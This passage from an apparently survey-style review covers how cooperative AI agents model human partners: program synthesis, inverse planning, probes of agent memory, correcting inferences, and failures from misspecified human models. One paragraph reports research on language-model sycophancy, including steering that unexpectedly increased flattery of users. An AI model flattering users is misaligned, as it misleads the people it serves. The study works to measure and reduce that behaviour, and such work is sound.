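Their method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), shows a language model a short record of someone's behaviour and asks for programs that could have produced it. It collects 30 programs and weights them with Bayes' rule:

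$$P(\lambda \mid h) \propto P(\lambda)\ \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here λ is a program, h is the record, o_i is what the person could observe at step i, and a_i is what they did. The prior P(λ) is the probability the language model gave to the program's text. Each program predicts one action at each step, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally to allow for mistakes. If ε were 0.1 and there were six possible actions, a step that one program predicted correctly and another did not would multiply the odds in favour of the first by 45. ROTE replaces programs that fit badly and predicts the next action by a weighted vote.

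The researchers tested ROTE in a small grid world with coloured blocks. The behaviour to be predicted came from ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or collecting blue blocks, and from ten people acting out their own interpretation of each script. ROTE made its predictions after observing only 20 steps. An imitation network first trained on 900 recordings of scripted behaviour, or 45,000 steps in all. ROTE was significantly more accurate than this network at predicting both the scripts and the people. When ROTE reused the programs it had written in one grid to predict the same scripted agent in another, its accuracy fell but was still higher than that of the other methods.

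The inverse-planning method used for comparison was AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose possible goals and beliefs and Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each one is. The researchers also prompted a language model directly for the next action. The table shows the accuracy of the best version of each method. The third row comes from a household simulator in which the observed agents were language models.

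| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Inverse planning (AutoToM) | Language model asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, several steps ahead | 52% | 20% | 34% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 16% | 18% |
| Household agents, next action | 54% | 5% | 33% |

These results are weak evidence about inverse planning in general. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in the grid world, which has six possible actions, and about 5 percent in the household, which has 19. So AutoToM did no better than chance in two of the three tests. With two of the three language models, its accuracy was zero in every test, which suggests that it produced no usable predictions. The models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. An inverse planner with a hand-built list of goals, like those Baker and colleagues used, might have done far better. The scripts also suited ROTE, since each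 was already a program.

Twenty-five people made similar predictions after watching three extra recordings of the behaviour. Overall, ROTE's accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns, but people were much better at predicting someone with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Inverse planning was designed for this kind of behaviour.

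ROTE's first prediction is slow because the language model has to write the programs. After that, the computer only has to run them, whereas the other two methods call a language model again for every step. ROTE therefore needs much less computation than they do when an agent has to look many steps ahead. But the study tested only ROTE's predictions, not whether they improve teamwork. Seow and colleagues' predictions of people did not improve it, and ROTE's, at 33 percent accuracy, might not either.

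### The missing comparison on equal budgets

None of these studies compares a population-trained agent with an explicit partner model given equal data, interaction and computation. Zhang and colleagues and Jing and colleagues tested only learned agents. Tisnikar and colleagues compared their method with simple assumptions about the partner, for example that the partner can do everything. In the grid world, ROTE and the imitation network were given the same 20 steps of each new agent's behavior, but ROTE also had a pre-trained language model, while the imitation network had 45,000 steps of training.

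Wang and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They tried standard reinforcement learning, without a population of partners, on complete recipes. It never succeeded within their computing budget, the size of which they do not give. The failure shows how much their agents gained from having the recipe divided into sub-tasks, but it is not evidence about the value of inferring a partner's intentions.

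To compare the approaches fairly, researchers could give both kinds of agent the same simulator and list of sub-tasks, then measure how well each works with a new person after one minute, five minutes and an hour. They would also have to report the training and computation behind each score. An agent that needs a billion steps of practice but adapts to a person within a minute could suit a product with a million users, while a laboratory with one robot and a new task every week might prefer to write the list of goals by hand.

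## What can be inspected and corrected in each approach

Suppose an assistant keeps bringing plates to a cook who wants onions. To fix this, someone has to read what the assistant has inferred about the cook, check that this inference is why it fetches plates, and correct the inference. A system can allow one of these steps without the others. For example, an engineer might find "wants a plate" in a network's memory when the network fetches plates for some other reason, so it would keep fetching them even if the engineer changed that entry.

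### What a posterior shows

An inverse planner stores a probability for every goal on its list, so anyone with access to the program can look these up and see how much each action changed them. In the corridor example with beta = 1, each step to the left multiplied the odds in favour of the tomato by 7.4. If one of those steps only got the cook out of somebody's way, an auditor can leave it out and recalculate.

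An engineer can also inspect how CLIPS gets from beliefs to actions. CLIPS uses the posterior to weight the cost of each action, so the engineer can rerun a decision with different probabilities and see whether the action changes. Readable names alone do not make this link inspectable. Ni and colleagues' hand-defined sub-goals have names, but the predictions only select a specialist, which is an ordinary network.

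A posterior is easy to correct, but the correction may not last. Suppose the cook in the corridor says they want lettuce, and the assistant sets lettuce to 90 percent. If the cook keeps walking left, perhaps to fetch a knife, two more steps make the tomato the more likely goal again, by about 6 to 1, because the edit changed the estimate but not the assumption behind the mistake. Setting lettuce to 100 percent would make the correction permanent, but no later action could change the estimate. The designer could instead add the knife to the list of goals or lower beta. With beta = 0.1, lettuce would still lead by about 6 to 1 after those two steps, but the assistant would also learn more slowly from every other action.

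### Correcting a user record

In *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) let users make the corrections. Their system extends SAMI, a program that introduces students to one another in Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science and has served more than 11,000 users. SAMI uses ChatGPT to extract facts such as hobbies and locations from each student's introductory post. It stores the facts in a record and matches students whose records overlap. The record is an explicit model that the student can dispute, although it contains facts about the student rather than a posterior over their goals.

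In the researchers' example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul. SAMI records Seoul as the student's current location and suggests contacts accordingly. When the student objects, a second layer of the program compares the complaint with written descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find the step that probably went wrong. It then classifies the mistake, looks up a repair for that step and replaces Seoul with Atlanta. A shorter account in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the message the student receives. The message lists what SAMI got wrong, which step caused the error, which phrase was misread and what has been changed.

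Kim and colleagues tested the system on 20 cases built from real student data, with complaints they wrote themselves. It corrected the record in 18 cases, but identified both the faulty step and the type of error in only 15. Most of the failures came from very short complaints, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed complaints, the system succeeded in all 20 cases. The researchers rated the explanation correct and complete in every case, but they scored each stage separately, so an explanation could get that rating and still give the wrong cause when the system had misidentified the error.

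The test covered reading and correcting the record, but not whether SAMI's later suggestions improved. They should, since the matching program works from the record. A home city is also easy to correct because the student knows it and can state it in a sentence, whereas few cooks could describe their own kitchen habits so exactly.

### Limits of a readable posterior

A posterior assigns probability only to the hypotheses that someone supplied. If the listed goals are making soup and making salad, but the person is clearing the table, the assistant may report soup at 97 percent, which is easy to read but misleading. An auditor therefore also needs to know how well the leading goal predicts the person's actions. Albrecht and colleagues' statistical test checks this for partner types.

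The hypotheses themselves may be hard to understand. Partner types written by an expert usually have a clear meaning. Learned types were often decision trees, according to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, and a patient reader can follow these as a series of questions. More recent methods use a neural encoder that represents a person as unlabelled numbers, and seeing those numbers would not help anyone correct the estimate.

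The reasoning also becomes hard to inspect when a neural network scores the evidence. In CLIPS, a planner calculates how a step towards a door changes the odds, so an engineer can trace the change. But a language model scores the person's words, and if it gives an unusual request too low a probability under the right plan, the engineer can see the number but not the reason for it. *MindZero*'s trained language model works without the planner, so there is no calculation to check. SAMI has the same weakness at an earlier stage, because its record shows that ChatGPT chose "Seoul" but not why.

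### What a probe can establish

A population-trained agent usually has no list of goals to look up, so researchers try to read its memory with linear probes, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did for partners' speeds. A probe turns the numbers in memory into a probability for each label:

$$P(k \mid h) \propto e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}$$

Here h is the list of numbers in memory, k is a label such as "fast", and w_k and b_k are values the researchers fit using games with partners whose speed they know. They leave the agent's network unchanged. If the probe predicts well in new games, the memory contains information related to the partner's speed.

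But the probe may be detecting something correlated with speed, such as the job the agent has given its partner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, gives the example of a probe for a word's part of speech that may instead be detecting how common the word is. It also warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the information is absent.

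Even a correct reading leaves open whether the agent uses the information. Suppose one number in memory, h₁, is 1 when the pot is full, another, h₂, is 1 when the partner is fast, and the network's preference for going to the pot is

$$3h_1 + 0h_2$$

A probe can read the partner's speed perfectly from h₂, yet this preference is the same with fast and slow partners.

To find out whether an agent uses the information a probe reads from its memory, researchers have to alter the memory and watch what the agent does. One such test, amnesic probing, removes the information that the probe relies on and measures the change in behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that this test has shown that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count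 objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from places that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, altering some places changed the answer although probes recovered little from them.

### What Cross-Environment Co-Play agents store about a partner

Zhang and colleagues looked in their agents for information about the partner's next move and skill. The agent already predicts the next state of the kitchen, so they could find the expected move without a probe, by comparing the partner's predicted position with its current one. This showed whether the agent expected the partner to stay put or step in a particular direction.

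The predictions were better than chance throughout the game, both with artificial partners and with people. They were more accurate for people who scored higher. Skilled players may be easier to predict, or people may score more when the agent anticipates them. If the first is true, the predictions would be least reliable for the beginners who most need help. An engineer can read these predictions, but editing them would not change the agent's next move, because the part of the network that chooses actions does not receive them.

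For skill, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to predict from the agent's memory at each step whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. In the agent they present as an example, accuracy was above chance and rose during the game. They did not find this in an agent trained by Jha and colleagues' method, which uses no partner population. When they applied the same classifiers to games with people, participants labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose.

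The researchers also checked whether the agents acted differently with partners of different skill. They collected 8,000 games and picked out situations that an agent had reached more than ten times with partners from every stage. For each situation s, they calculated

$$I(A;Z \mid s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(a \mid s,z)\ \|\ \bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\bigr)$$

where z is the partner's training stage, π(a | s, z) gives how often the agent took each action with partners from that stage, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. The result is zero if the agent acts the same way with all of them. If it stepped up 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time with early, middle and late partners, and otherwise stepped left, the result would be 0.13.

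In all five standard kitchens, the average was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled the stage labels. In one Coordination Ring situation, for example, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer, right-hand pot, which the partner can be expected to fill, but with a poorly trained one it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

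This is stronger evidence than a probe alone. The kitchen looks the same in each comparison, so the agent's choice must depend partly on its memory of the game. But the memory also holds other things that differ between games with good and bad partners, such as what the agent was in the middle of doing. The analysis does not show that the pattern the classifier detects is what makes the agent go to the upper pot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the memory captures a partner's broad skill rather than specific intentions, and suggest separating what it holds about the partner from what it holds about the kitchen.

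### Altering what a network has inferred

The missing experiment is to take a game with a poor partner, shift the agent's memory towards the classifier's "late" pattern, and check whether the agent now uses the right-hand pot. No published study appears to have done this with a population-trained agent's information about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, starting an agent with the memory it had at the end of an earlier game with the same partner.

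A related experiment suggests that editing an agent's internal representations could work. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used patterns found by probes to rewrite an agent's internal plan in a box-pushing puzzle, and the agent then followed the worse route the researchers had chosen. Like kitchen agents, this agent was trained by reinforcement learning, but it had no partner, and the edited plan covered only its own actions.

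Two studies have altered what language models infer about the people they talk to. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had one model play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor, and none stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79 percent accuracy against 25 percent for guessing. But editing that layer changed almost nothing. When the researchers inserted the difference between two levels of expertise there, only 1 percent of the effect reached the end of the network, compared with 86 percent when they inserted it at layer 36.

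The researchers measured the effect with another probe in the last layer sampled, where expertise is hard to read. A check without a probe also found that changes in the earliest layers had little effect, while changes by layer 32 had a much larger one. Changes in late layers altered about a third of the five most likely next words. However, these results come from one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

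Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, connected the edits more directly to behaviour. They asked models to rate assumptions about a user, such as that the user is seeking validation, and fitted probes to predict the ratings from the models' internal numbers. By shifting those numbers, they could make a model less likely to tell users that they were in the right. But contrary to their expectation, strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the model more likely to flatter. The label on an internal variable therefore suggests what changing it will do, but researchers still need to test the effect.

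Another option is to build editable variables into the network from the start. In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) train teams with a layer of "cooperation concepts", each with a probability that a person can overwrite, for example by raising it from 0.1 to 1. They describe this edit but do not report whether it changes how the team plays. There is reason to doubt that it would. The concepts help estimate the value of the team's joint action, but the method requires the best joint action to be the one in which each agent takes the action that its own estimates rate highest. Editing a concept could therefore alter the estimated value without changing what any agent does.

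A kitchen test would also have to continue after the first changed move. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend. If the agent went to the right-hand pot and its poor partner never filled it, the agent might soon return to its original estimate, just as the tomato regained its lead in the corridor.

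Programs written by language models avoid much of this difficulty. Chirra and colleagues print the complete program, about two pages long, that GPT-6 Astra wrote for one OvercookedV2 kitchen. An engineer can find the line that interprets a partner's signal, change it and run the game again.

### Legibility and the impression of being understood

The points above concern what an engineer can find out. A user sees only how the agent behaves during a game, and may feel that it is adapting without knowing what it has inferred. Studies have often measured either whether users feel the agent is adapting or whether they know what it has inferred, but not both.

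| System | What researchers could read | Did they test a correction? | What users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Partner's skill and next move | No | Whether it adapted, frustrated them or got in their way |
| Agent trained by Mon-Williams and colleagues | Partner's speed | No | No human participants |
| Jha and colleagues' agent | Not examined in their human study | No | Whether it adapted, and how enjoyable it was |
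| CLIPS | Probability of each goal | No | Nobody used it |
| SAMI with corrections | Facts about the user | Yes, to the record only | Not measured in the 20 test cases |

CLIPS's close agreement with human raters belongs in neither category, because the raters judged the same puzzles without seeing its posterior or receiving its help. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users thought significantly better of SAMI when it revised its behaviour and explained how. That is a good reason to offer explanations, but a user could be just as pleased with a wrong one.

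Cross-Environment Co-Play is the only system in the table with both kinds of evidence. Participants rated it the most adaptive, and the researchers could partly infer participants' skill from the agent's memory. But the researchers didn't show participants that estimate or give them a way to change it. If the agent wrongly classed someone as a beginner, that person could try to correct it only by playing better.

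People rated Jha and colleagues' agents as more adaptive than the others in the study, but Zhang and colleagues' classifier could not read a partner's skill from the memory of an agent trained in the same way. This comparison spans two studies and rests on one example agent, and a linear classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Still, an agent that handles many situations well and keeps out of people's way could be rated as highly adaptive without storing anything about the person that an engineer could correct.

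## How each approach fails with real people

An agent that most people find adaptive can still fail with a new person, and in both approaches the cause is often something its designer assumed about people. Designers who train an agent with a population of partners assume that real people will resemble those partners, while those who write an explicit model assume that a person has one of the listed goals and pursues it in the expected way. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed model and how people behave misspecification.

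### Unfamiliar people and unlisted goals

Artificial agents can behave very differently from people even in a simple game. In a small pilot reported in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) had 20 people and 45 trained agents each play alone, landing a simulated spacecraft with a main engine and side thrusters. The people pressed the side thrusters about once a second, and the agents about six times a second. Across 22 features of play, the difference between the agents and the people was 6.2 times the difference between two random halves of the human group. For agents with human-like reaction delays and limited perception, it was 3.5 times.

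The researchers then split the controls between two partners. A Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 280 points with new partners made the same way as its training partners, but 233 with partners made in three other ways. More than half of that drop came from the partners with human-like delays, which were the hardest for every agent. An agent trained with delayed partners did about as well overall with unfamiliar partners as the Fictitious Co-Play agent. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people, which will also test whether cross-play scores predict results with people.

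Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that adding more kinds of partner cannot cover everything people do. More variety can even hurt, as Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* (2026) with the quality-diversity population described earlier. *ROTATE* (2025) instead searches for partners with whom the agent has the most room to improve. Suppose the agent scores 40 with a partner when the best possible teammate would score 100. The gap, called regret, is 60, so this partner is worth practising with. Every teammate scores zero with a saboteur who blocks the serving counter, so the regret is zero and training can ignore that partner.

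Sheng and Paleja train the agent to steer the team. A network estimates which training teams the current play resembles, and the agent earns a bonus for moving play towards the better ones. For example, if play is equally likely to resemble a team with a quality score of 0.4 or one with a score of 0.8, its estimated quality is 0.6. If the probability for the better team then rises to 75 percent, the estimate rises to 0.7 and the agent earns a bonus based on the difference.

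Ten people worked alone with this agent, and another 20 worked with it in pairs. In a kitchen that needs a long chain of hand-offs, those working alone scored 251 with it, compared with 217 for MEP and 174 for GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja report significant advantages in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size, so steering helps in some kitchens but is not a general solution.

The matching failure of an explicit model is a goal missing from its list, as in the earlier case of a person clearing the table when the list contains only soup and salad. Suppose someone making soup would go to the plates on 30 percent of trips and someone making salad on 20 percent, while this person goes there on half. After 40 trips, 20 of them to the plates, the odds of soup over salad are

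$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2}\right)^{20}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{20}\approx 230$$

The assistant is now 99.6 percent sure the person is making soup, although someone making soup would visit the plates that often less than 1 percent of the time. More trips make the error worse, because the assistant shifts nearly all the probability to the listed goal whose predictions are closest to what the person does, even if those predictions are poor.

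A designer could add a "none of these" option predicting that half of the person's trips will be to the plates. Even if the assistant gave this option only a 5 percent chance at the start, the option would be 3.4 times as likely as soup after the same 40 trips. The assistant would then have a reason to stop or ask, though it still wouldn't know what the person wanted. The option happens to match the person exactly here, and one that matched less closely would take longer to become more likely than soup.

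### Robustness tests since 2021

A study with a few dozen people may miss an agent's rarest failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) therefore adapted unit tests from software engineering, designing short Overcooked scenes in which the right response is obvious. In one, the partner stands still, so the agent has to take over all the work. In another, the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, so the agent has to move aside.

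None of the trained agents scored above 65 percent. A hand-built planner, which lists the remaining tasks and takes its partner into account, passed 86 percent of the tests with unusual situations and 95 percent of those with unusual partners. It also passed 75 percent of the tests meant to require memory, although it kept almost no record of the past. This is evidence for explicit planning, but the same team wrote the planner and the tests, and people design such planners to do what seems obvious to them.

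The tests also revealed trade-offs that weren't visible in the average score. When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations in recorded human play, agents passed more tests, but their average score stayed the same or fell. Training with a population of cloned human models improved both measures. Training with a population of planners usually had no effect or made both worse, perhaps because the planners differed so much that the agent couldn't learn to work with them all.

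Knott and colleagues also suggested varying the kitchens, and later work showed that agents trained in a single kitchen perform very poorly in unseen layouts. Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens, and their agent also outscored its competitors in the five standard kitchens when paired with partners trained to imitate human play. Teiletche and colleagues report scores with the worst partner as well as averages. These later studies use different measures, so they do not show how far today's agents have improved on 65 percent.

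### Partners who make mistakes

People also make mistakes while pursuing a familiar goal. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) tests agents for this by making the partner's actions increasingly random and measuring what share of the original score the team keeps. In Overcooked, agents trained to be risk-averse did best with unfamiliar partners, while allowing for imperfect choices without risk aversion brought little benefit. The measure can overrate a weak agent, since a team that scores 10 with both a good partner and a clumsy one keeps 100% of its score.

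Another remedy is to train with poor partners, as in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which reports higher scores with people and fewer collisions per delivery. Scores with people were still generally lower than scores between artificial agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

An explicit model allows for mistakes through beta, the rationality parameter. In the earlier corridor, with tomatoes at the left end and lettuce at the right, suppose a person with beta = 0.1 wants a tomato. Each step goes the wrong way with probability

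$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2}}\approx 0.45$$

so the first two steps both go towards the lettuce about 20 percent of the time. An assistant that assumes beta = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of lettuce by e² for each of these steps. After two steps it is 98 percent sure of lettuce. An assistant that assumes 0.1 multiplies the odds by only e^0.2 each time and is 60 percent sure.

Both assistants favour the wrong goal, but only the first is confident enough to act on it. With this person, two steps in the same direction point to the right goal just 60 percent of the time, so the first assistant's 98 percent confidence is far too high. Even after ten steps, it would still be at least 98 percent sure of the wrong goal, lettuce, about 26 percent of the time.

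Setting beta too low makes an assistant slow to learn, so it may do better to weigh several values, as CLIPS does. If it starts with equal weight on 0.1 and 1, two steps towards the lettuce raise its estimate that the person wants the lettuce to 83 percent, and any step back increases the weight on 0.1.

However, no value of beta can represent a mistake in planning. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people an animated figure that wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. The figure used its only key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys, so it could no longer reach the gem. Observers recognised the goal as soon as the door opened. The softmax model assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one that needed no key, because it assumes that the figure has planned the whole route.

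Alanqary and colleagues dropped this assumption and modelled a figure that plans only a few steps ahead and sometimes slips. Across 16 such scenes, the model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 observers. It did slightly worse than simpler models in scenes where the only mistakes were slips. The list of goals was also still fixed in advance.

### How errors about people become errors about goals

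Better human models would be little protection if a small error in the model could still produce a large error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this can happen. In tasks with continuous actions, for any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. This person departs from the model's predictions at the recorded actions and almost nowhere else, so a real person is unlikely to behave this way.

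They also prove a reassuring result for people whose preferences respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. Under a precise version of this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde{\theta}-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\right]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid s)\ \|\ \tilde{\pi}(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\right]$$

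Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, π* is how the person behaves and π̃ is how the model predicts they will behave. The right side averages the model's error over the situations the person actually reaches. The constant c is larger when actions reveal the reward more clearly. The left side is a squared error, so halving the bound on the reward error requires cutting the model's error to a quarter.

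Hong and colleagues tested this with recordings from ten people playing a version of the spacecraft game in which the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before travelling far enough sideways, so an assistant that assumed near-perfect flying was wrong about where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as the assumed model was moved closer to one cloned from the players. This is encouraging, but the test had only one unknown number, and a small error in the reward can still matter a lot if the assistant uses it in a new setting.

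Being wrong about how people err can also do more harm than the errors themselves. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An assistant that assumes softmax choice infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's tests, this wrong assumption harmed inference much more than differences between types of irrationality did when the assistant knew the type.

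### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

The pragmatic assistants described earlier assume that people choose actions partly to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when this is false. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a person who is just walking somewhere uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass.

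Suppose a robot thinks grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone use the pavement. An ordinary robot becomes 67 percent sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes the person is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot will reach this false conclusion half the time.

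The opposite mistake is safer. If U is the team's score, with the person first and the robot second, Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U(\text{teaching},\text{pragmatic})\ge U(\text{teaching},\text{ordinary})\ge U(\text{literal},\text{ordinary})\ge U(\text{literal},\text{pragmatic})$$

where a literal person is one who isn't teaching. The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle step holds because teaching, by definition, does not make things worse with an ordinary robot. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

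Both robots then learned from recordings of 60 people walking through grids in which each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a penalty. Some participants knew that a learner would watch them. Even from these participants, the ordinary robot inferred the penalties at least as accurately as the pragmatic one, although the difference was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did. In simulation, this mismatch lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, too small a drop to explain the whole result.

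A model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine observations in which one model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does. After applying Bayes' rule, the first model gives the correct set of goals a probability of 12.5 percent, and the second gives it 14.8 percent. The second model exaggerates how often one goal leads to an ambiguous action, which happens to favour the right goal in most of the ambiguous cases. Designers should therefore test how accurately a model infers goals as well as how well it predicts actions.

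### Early errors that compound

So far the assistant has only watched, but once it acts on a wrong guess, it changes the kitchen and may make the person's goal harder to infer. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, saw this in a cooking task with 30 recipes, many of which begin the same way. One of the researchers was making a kale and tomato smoothie with a robot that used a version of Bayesian Delegation, but the robot poured tomato into a pan and added lettuce. It made ten unnecessary moves, and its early mistakes made the recipe hard to identify even at the end. Bayesian Delegation may have contributed to the problem because it counts an agent's own moves as evidence about the team's plan.

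The study's remedy is to have the robot act so that the person's next action helps reveal their goal. For each situation, the robot predicts what someone with each goal would do next and measures how much these predictions differ. Suppose it is unsure whether the person wants a parfait, which needs sugar, or oatmeal, which needs salt. If it fetches a spoon, which both recipes use, the person has to take the next step that distinguishes them. If people fetch the right ingredient 90 percent of the time, seeing the person reach for the sugar shifts the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of the parfait. The robot weighs this information against the risk of doing something useless, so it prefers steps that many recipes share.

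In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. Teams using this method needed 0.70 extra steps, compared with 11.0 for teams using Bayesian Delegation. Teams with a robot that only tried to gain as much information as possible needed 7.0 extra steps, so seeking information is not enough if the robot's own actions are unhelpful.

The comparison makes Bayesian Delegation look weaker than it is. Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to a task where partners take turns and cannot share a sub-task, although sharing sub-tasks had been important to its success in Wang and colleagues' kitchen task. It also looked two moves ahead, while the new method looked four. The simulated people always followed a valid recipe and never changed their minds. The two trials with a physical robot both used a researcher as the partner.

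An assistant can also limit the damage from a wrong guess by not treating its best guess as certain. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that has just entered a junction and might turn left across a robot's path. A method that keeps only the most likely explanation may conclude that the car will go straight, while one that keeps the whole posterior can still prepare for the turn. In the paper's simulations, keeping the whole posterior led to safer driving without making the robot less efficient. Drivers at a junction have separate goals, so the result may not carry over exactly to a shared kitchen.

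### People who adapt in return

An agent trained with a population of frozen partners usually gets no practice with people who adapt to it, and coordination can fail when both sides adapt. Suppose two cooks choose different recipes, and each then switches to the other's. They still disagree. If both instead wait for the other to choose, neither cooks anything.

Training two adapting agents together does not solve this. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a kitchen with three possible recipes. The agents succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19 percent of the time with unfamiliar ones. They had formed private conventions, and some unfamiliar pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same dish.

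NestRL trains agents in layers. The bottom layer consists of hand-designed cooks that each stick to one recipe. Agents in the next layer learn to adapt by training with these cooks. The researchers then freeze the adaptive agents' networks and use these agents as partners to train the final agent. The partners still adapt during play, so the final agent can learn how its choices affect them.

The middle layer learned to let its partner commit to a recipe first, and did so in 86 percent of games. The final agent committed first in 80 percent of games with these adaptive partners, whereas agents trained only with the fixed cooks did so in 23 to 46 percent and often got stuck. When partners could make only some of the recipes, the final agent learned to pick up an ingredient and watch how the partner responded.

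Biswas and colleagues applied the same layered training to six network designs, including LIAM and PACE. With unfamiliar adaptive partners, the designs succeeded 35 to 63 percent of the time under their original training and 68 to 92 percent under layered training. Their own design improved from 63 to 82 percent but was not the best under layered training, so the training probably mattered more than the network. But the test partners came from the same procedure as the adaptive training partners, which gave the layered agents an advantage.

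Twenty-five people each played two rounds of five games with the NestRL agent and with PACE under its original training. Teams delivered a dish in 80 percent of games with NestRL and 52 percent with PACE. The success rate also rose during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and participants rated NestRL as more adaptive. Both partners could choose any recipe, so the experiment tested whether they could agree on one, not whether the agent could help a partner with a private goal. NestRL also assumes a particular depth of reasoning, and people may adapt in other ways.

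### Noticing a failure while it happens

Some of these failures give a warning that either the machine or the person could notice.

| Failure | What the machine could check | What the person would see |
|---|---|---|
| Person unlike the training partners | Wrong predictions, if it makes any | Collisions, waiting or neglected jobs |
| Goal missing from the list | Whether the leading goal explains the actions | Help with the wrong task |
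| Beta set too high | Frequent changes of direction | Confident help towards the wrong goal |
| Literal person taken for a teacher | Later actions that contradict the lesson | An option the robot never uses |
| Early errors that compound | The person undoing or ignoring its work | Wrong ingredients |
| Both partners adapting | Repeated switching or waiting | The same deadlock |

An explicit model allows a precise first check for a wrong goal, but the check may come too late. In the corridor, an assistant that assumes beta = 1 expects someone who wants lettuce to take two steps towards it 78 percent of the time, so nothing looks wrong when a person who wants a tomato happens to take those steps. If the person takes ten steps, five in each direction, the problem is obvious, because someone with beta = 1 would step the wrong way that often only 0.4 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot's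 mistake about the grass could last much longer, because the robot would keep to the pavement and the person might think it preferred that route.

A population-trained agent usually has no named goals to test, and a low score could just mean that its partner is slow. Zhang and colleagues' agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, so a designer could treat a run of wrong predictions as a warning. But its predictions were less accurate for people who scored poorly, so the warning would often go off with beginners, whether or not the agent was helping them.

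## Assistants built on language models

The assistants in this section are themselves language models, whereas CLIPS used a language model to interpret instructions and PopGen used one to write training partners. Someone using a chatbot can say what they want, while a kitchen agent has to learn about a person mostly from their movements. But people rarely say everything at the start. Someone who asks for a blog post about learning a language may not mention the audience or tone until they have seen a draft.

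Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, write the aim of training such an assistant as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u_0,z),\,\tau}\left[R(\tau,z)\right]$$

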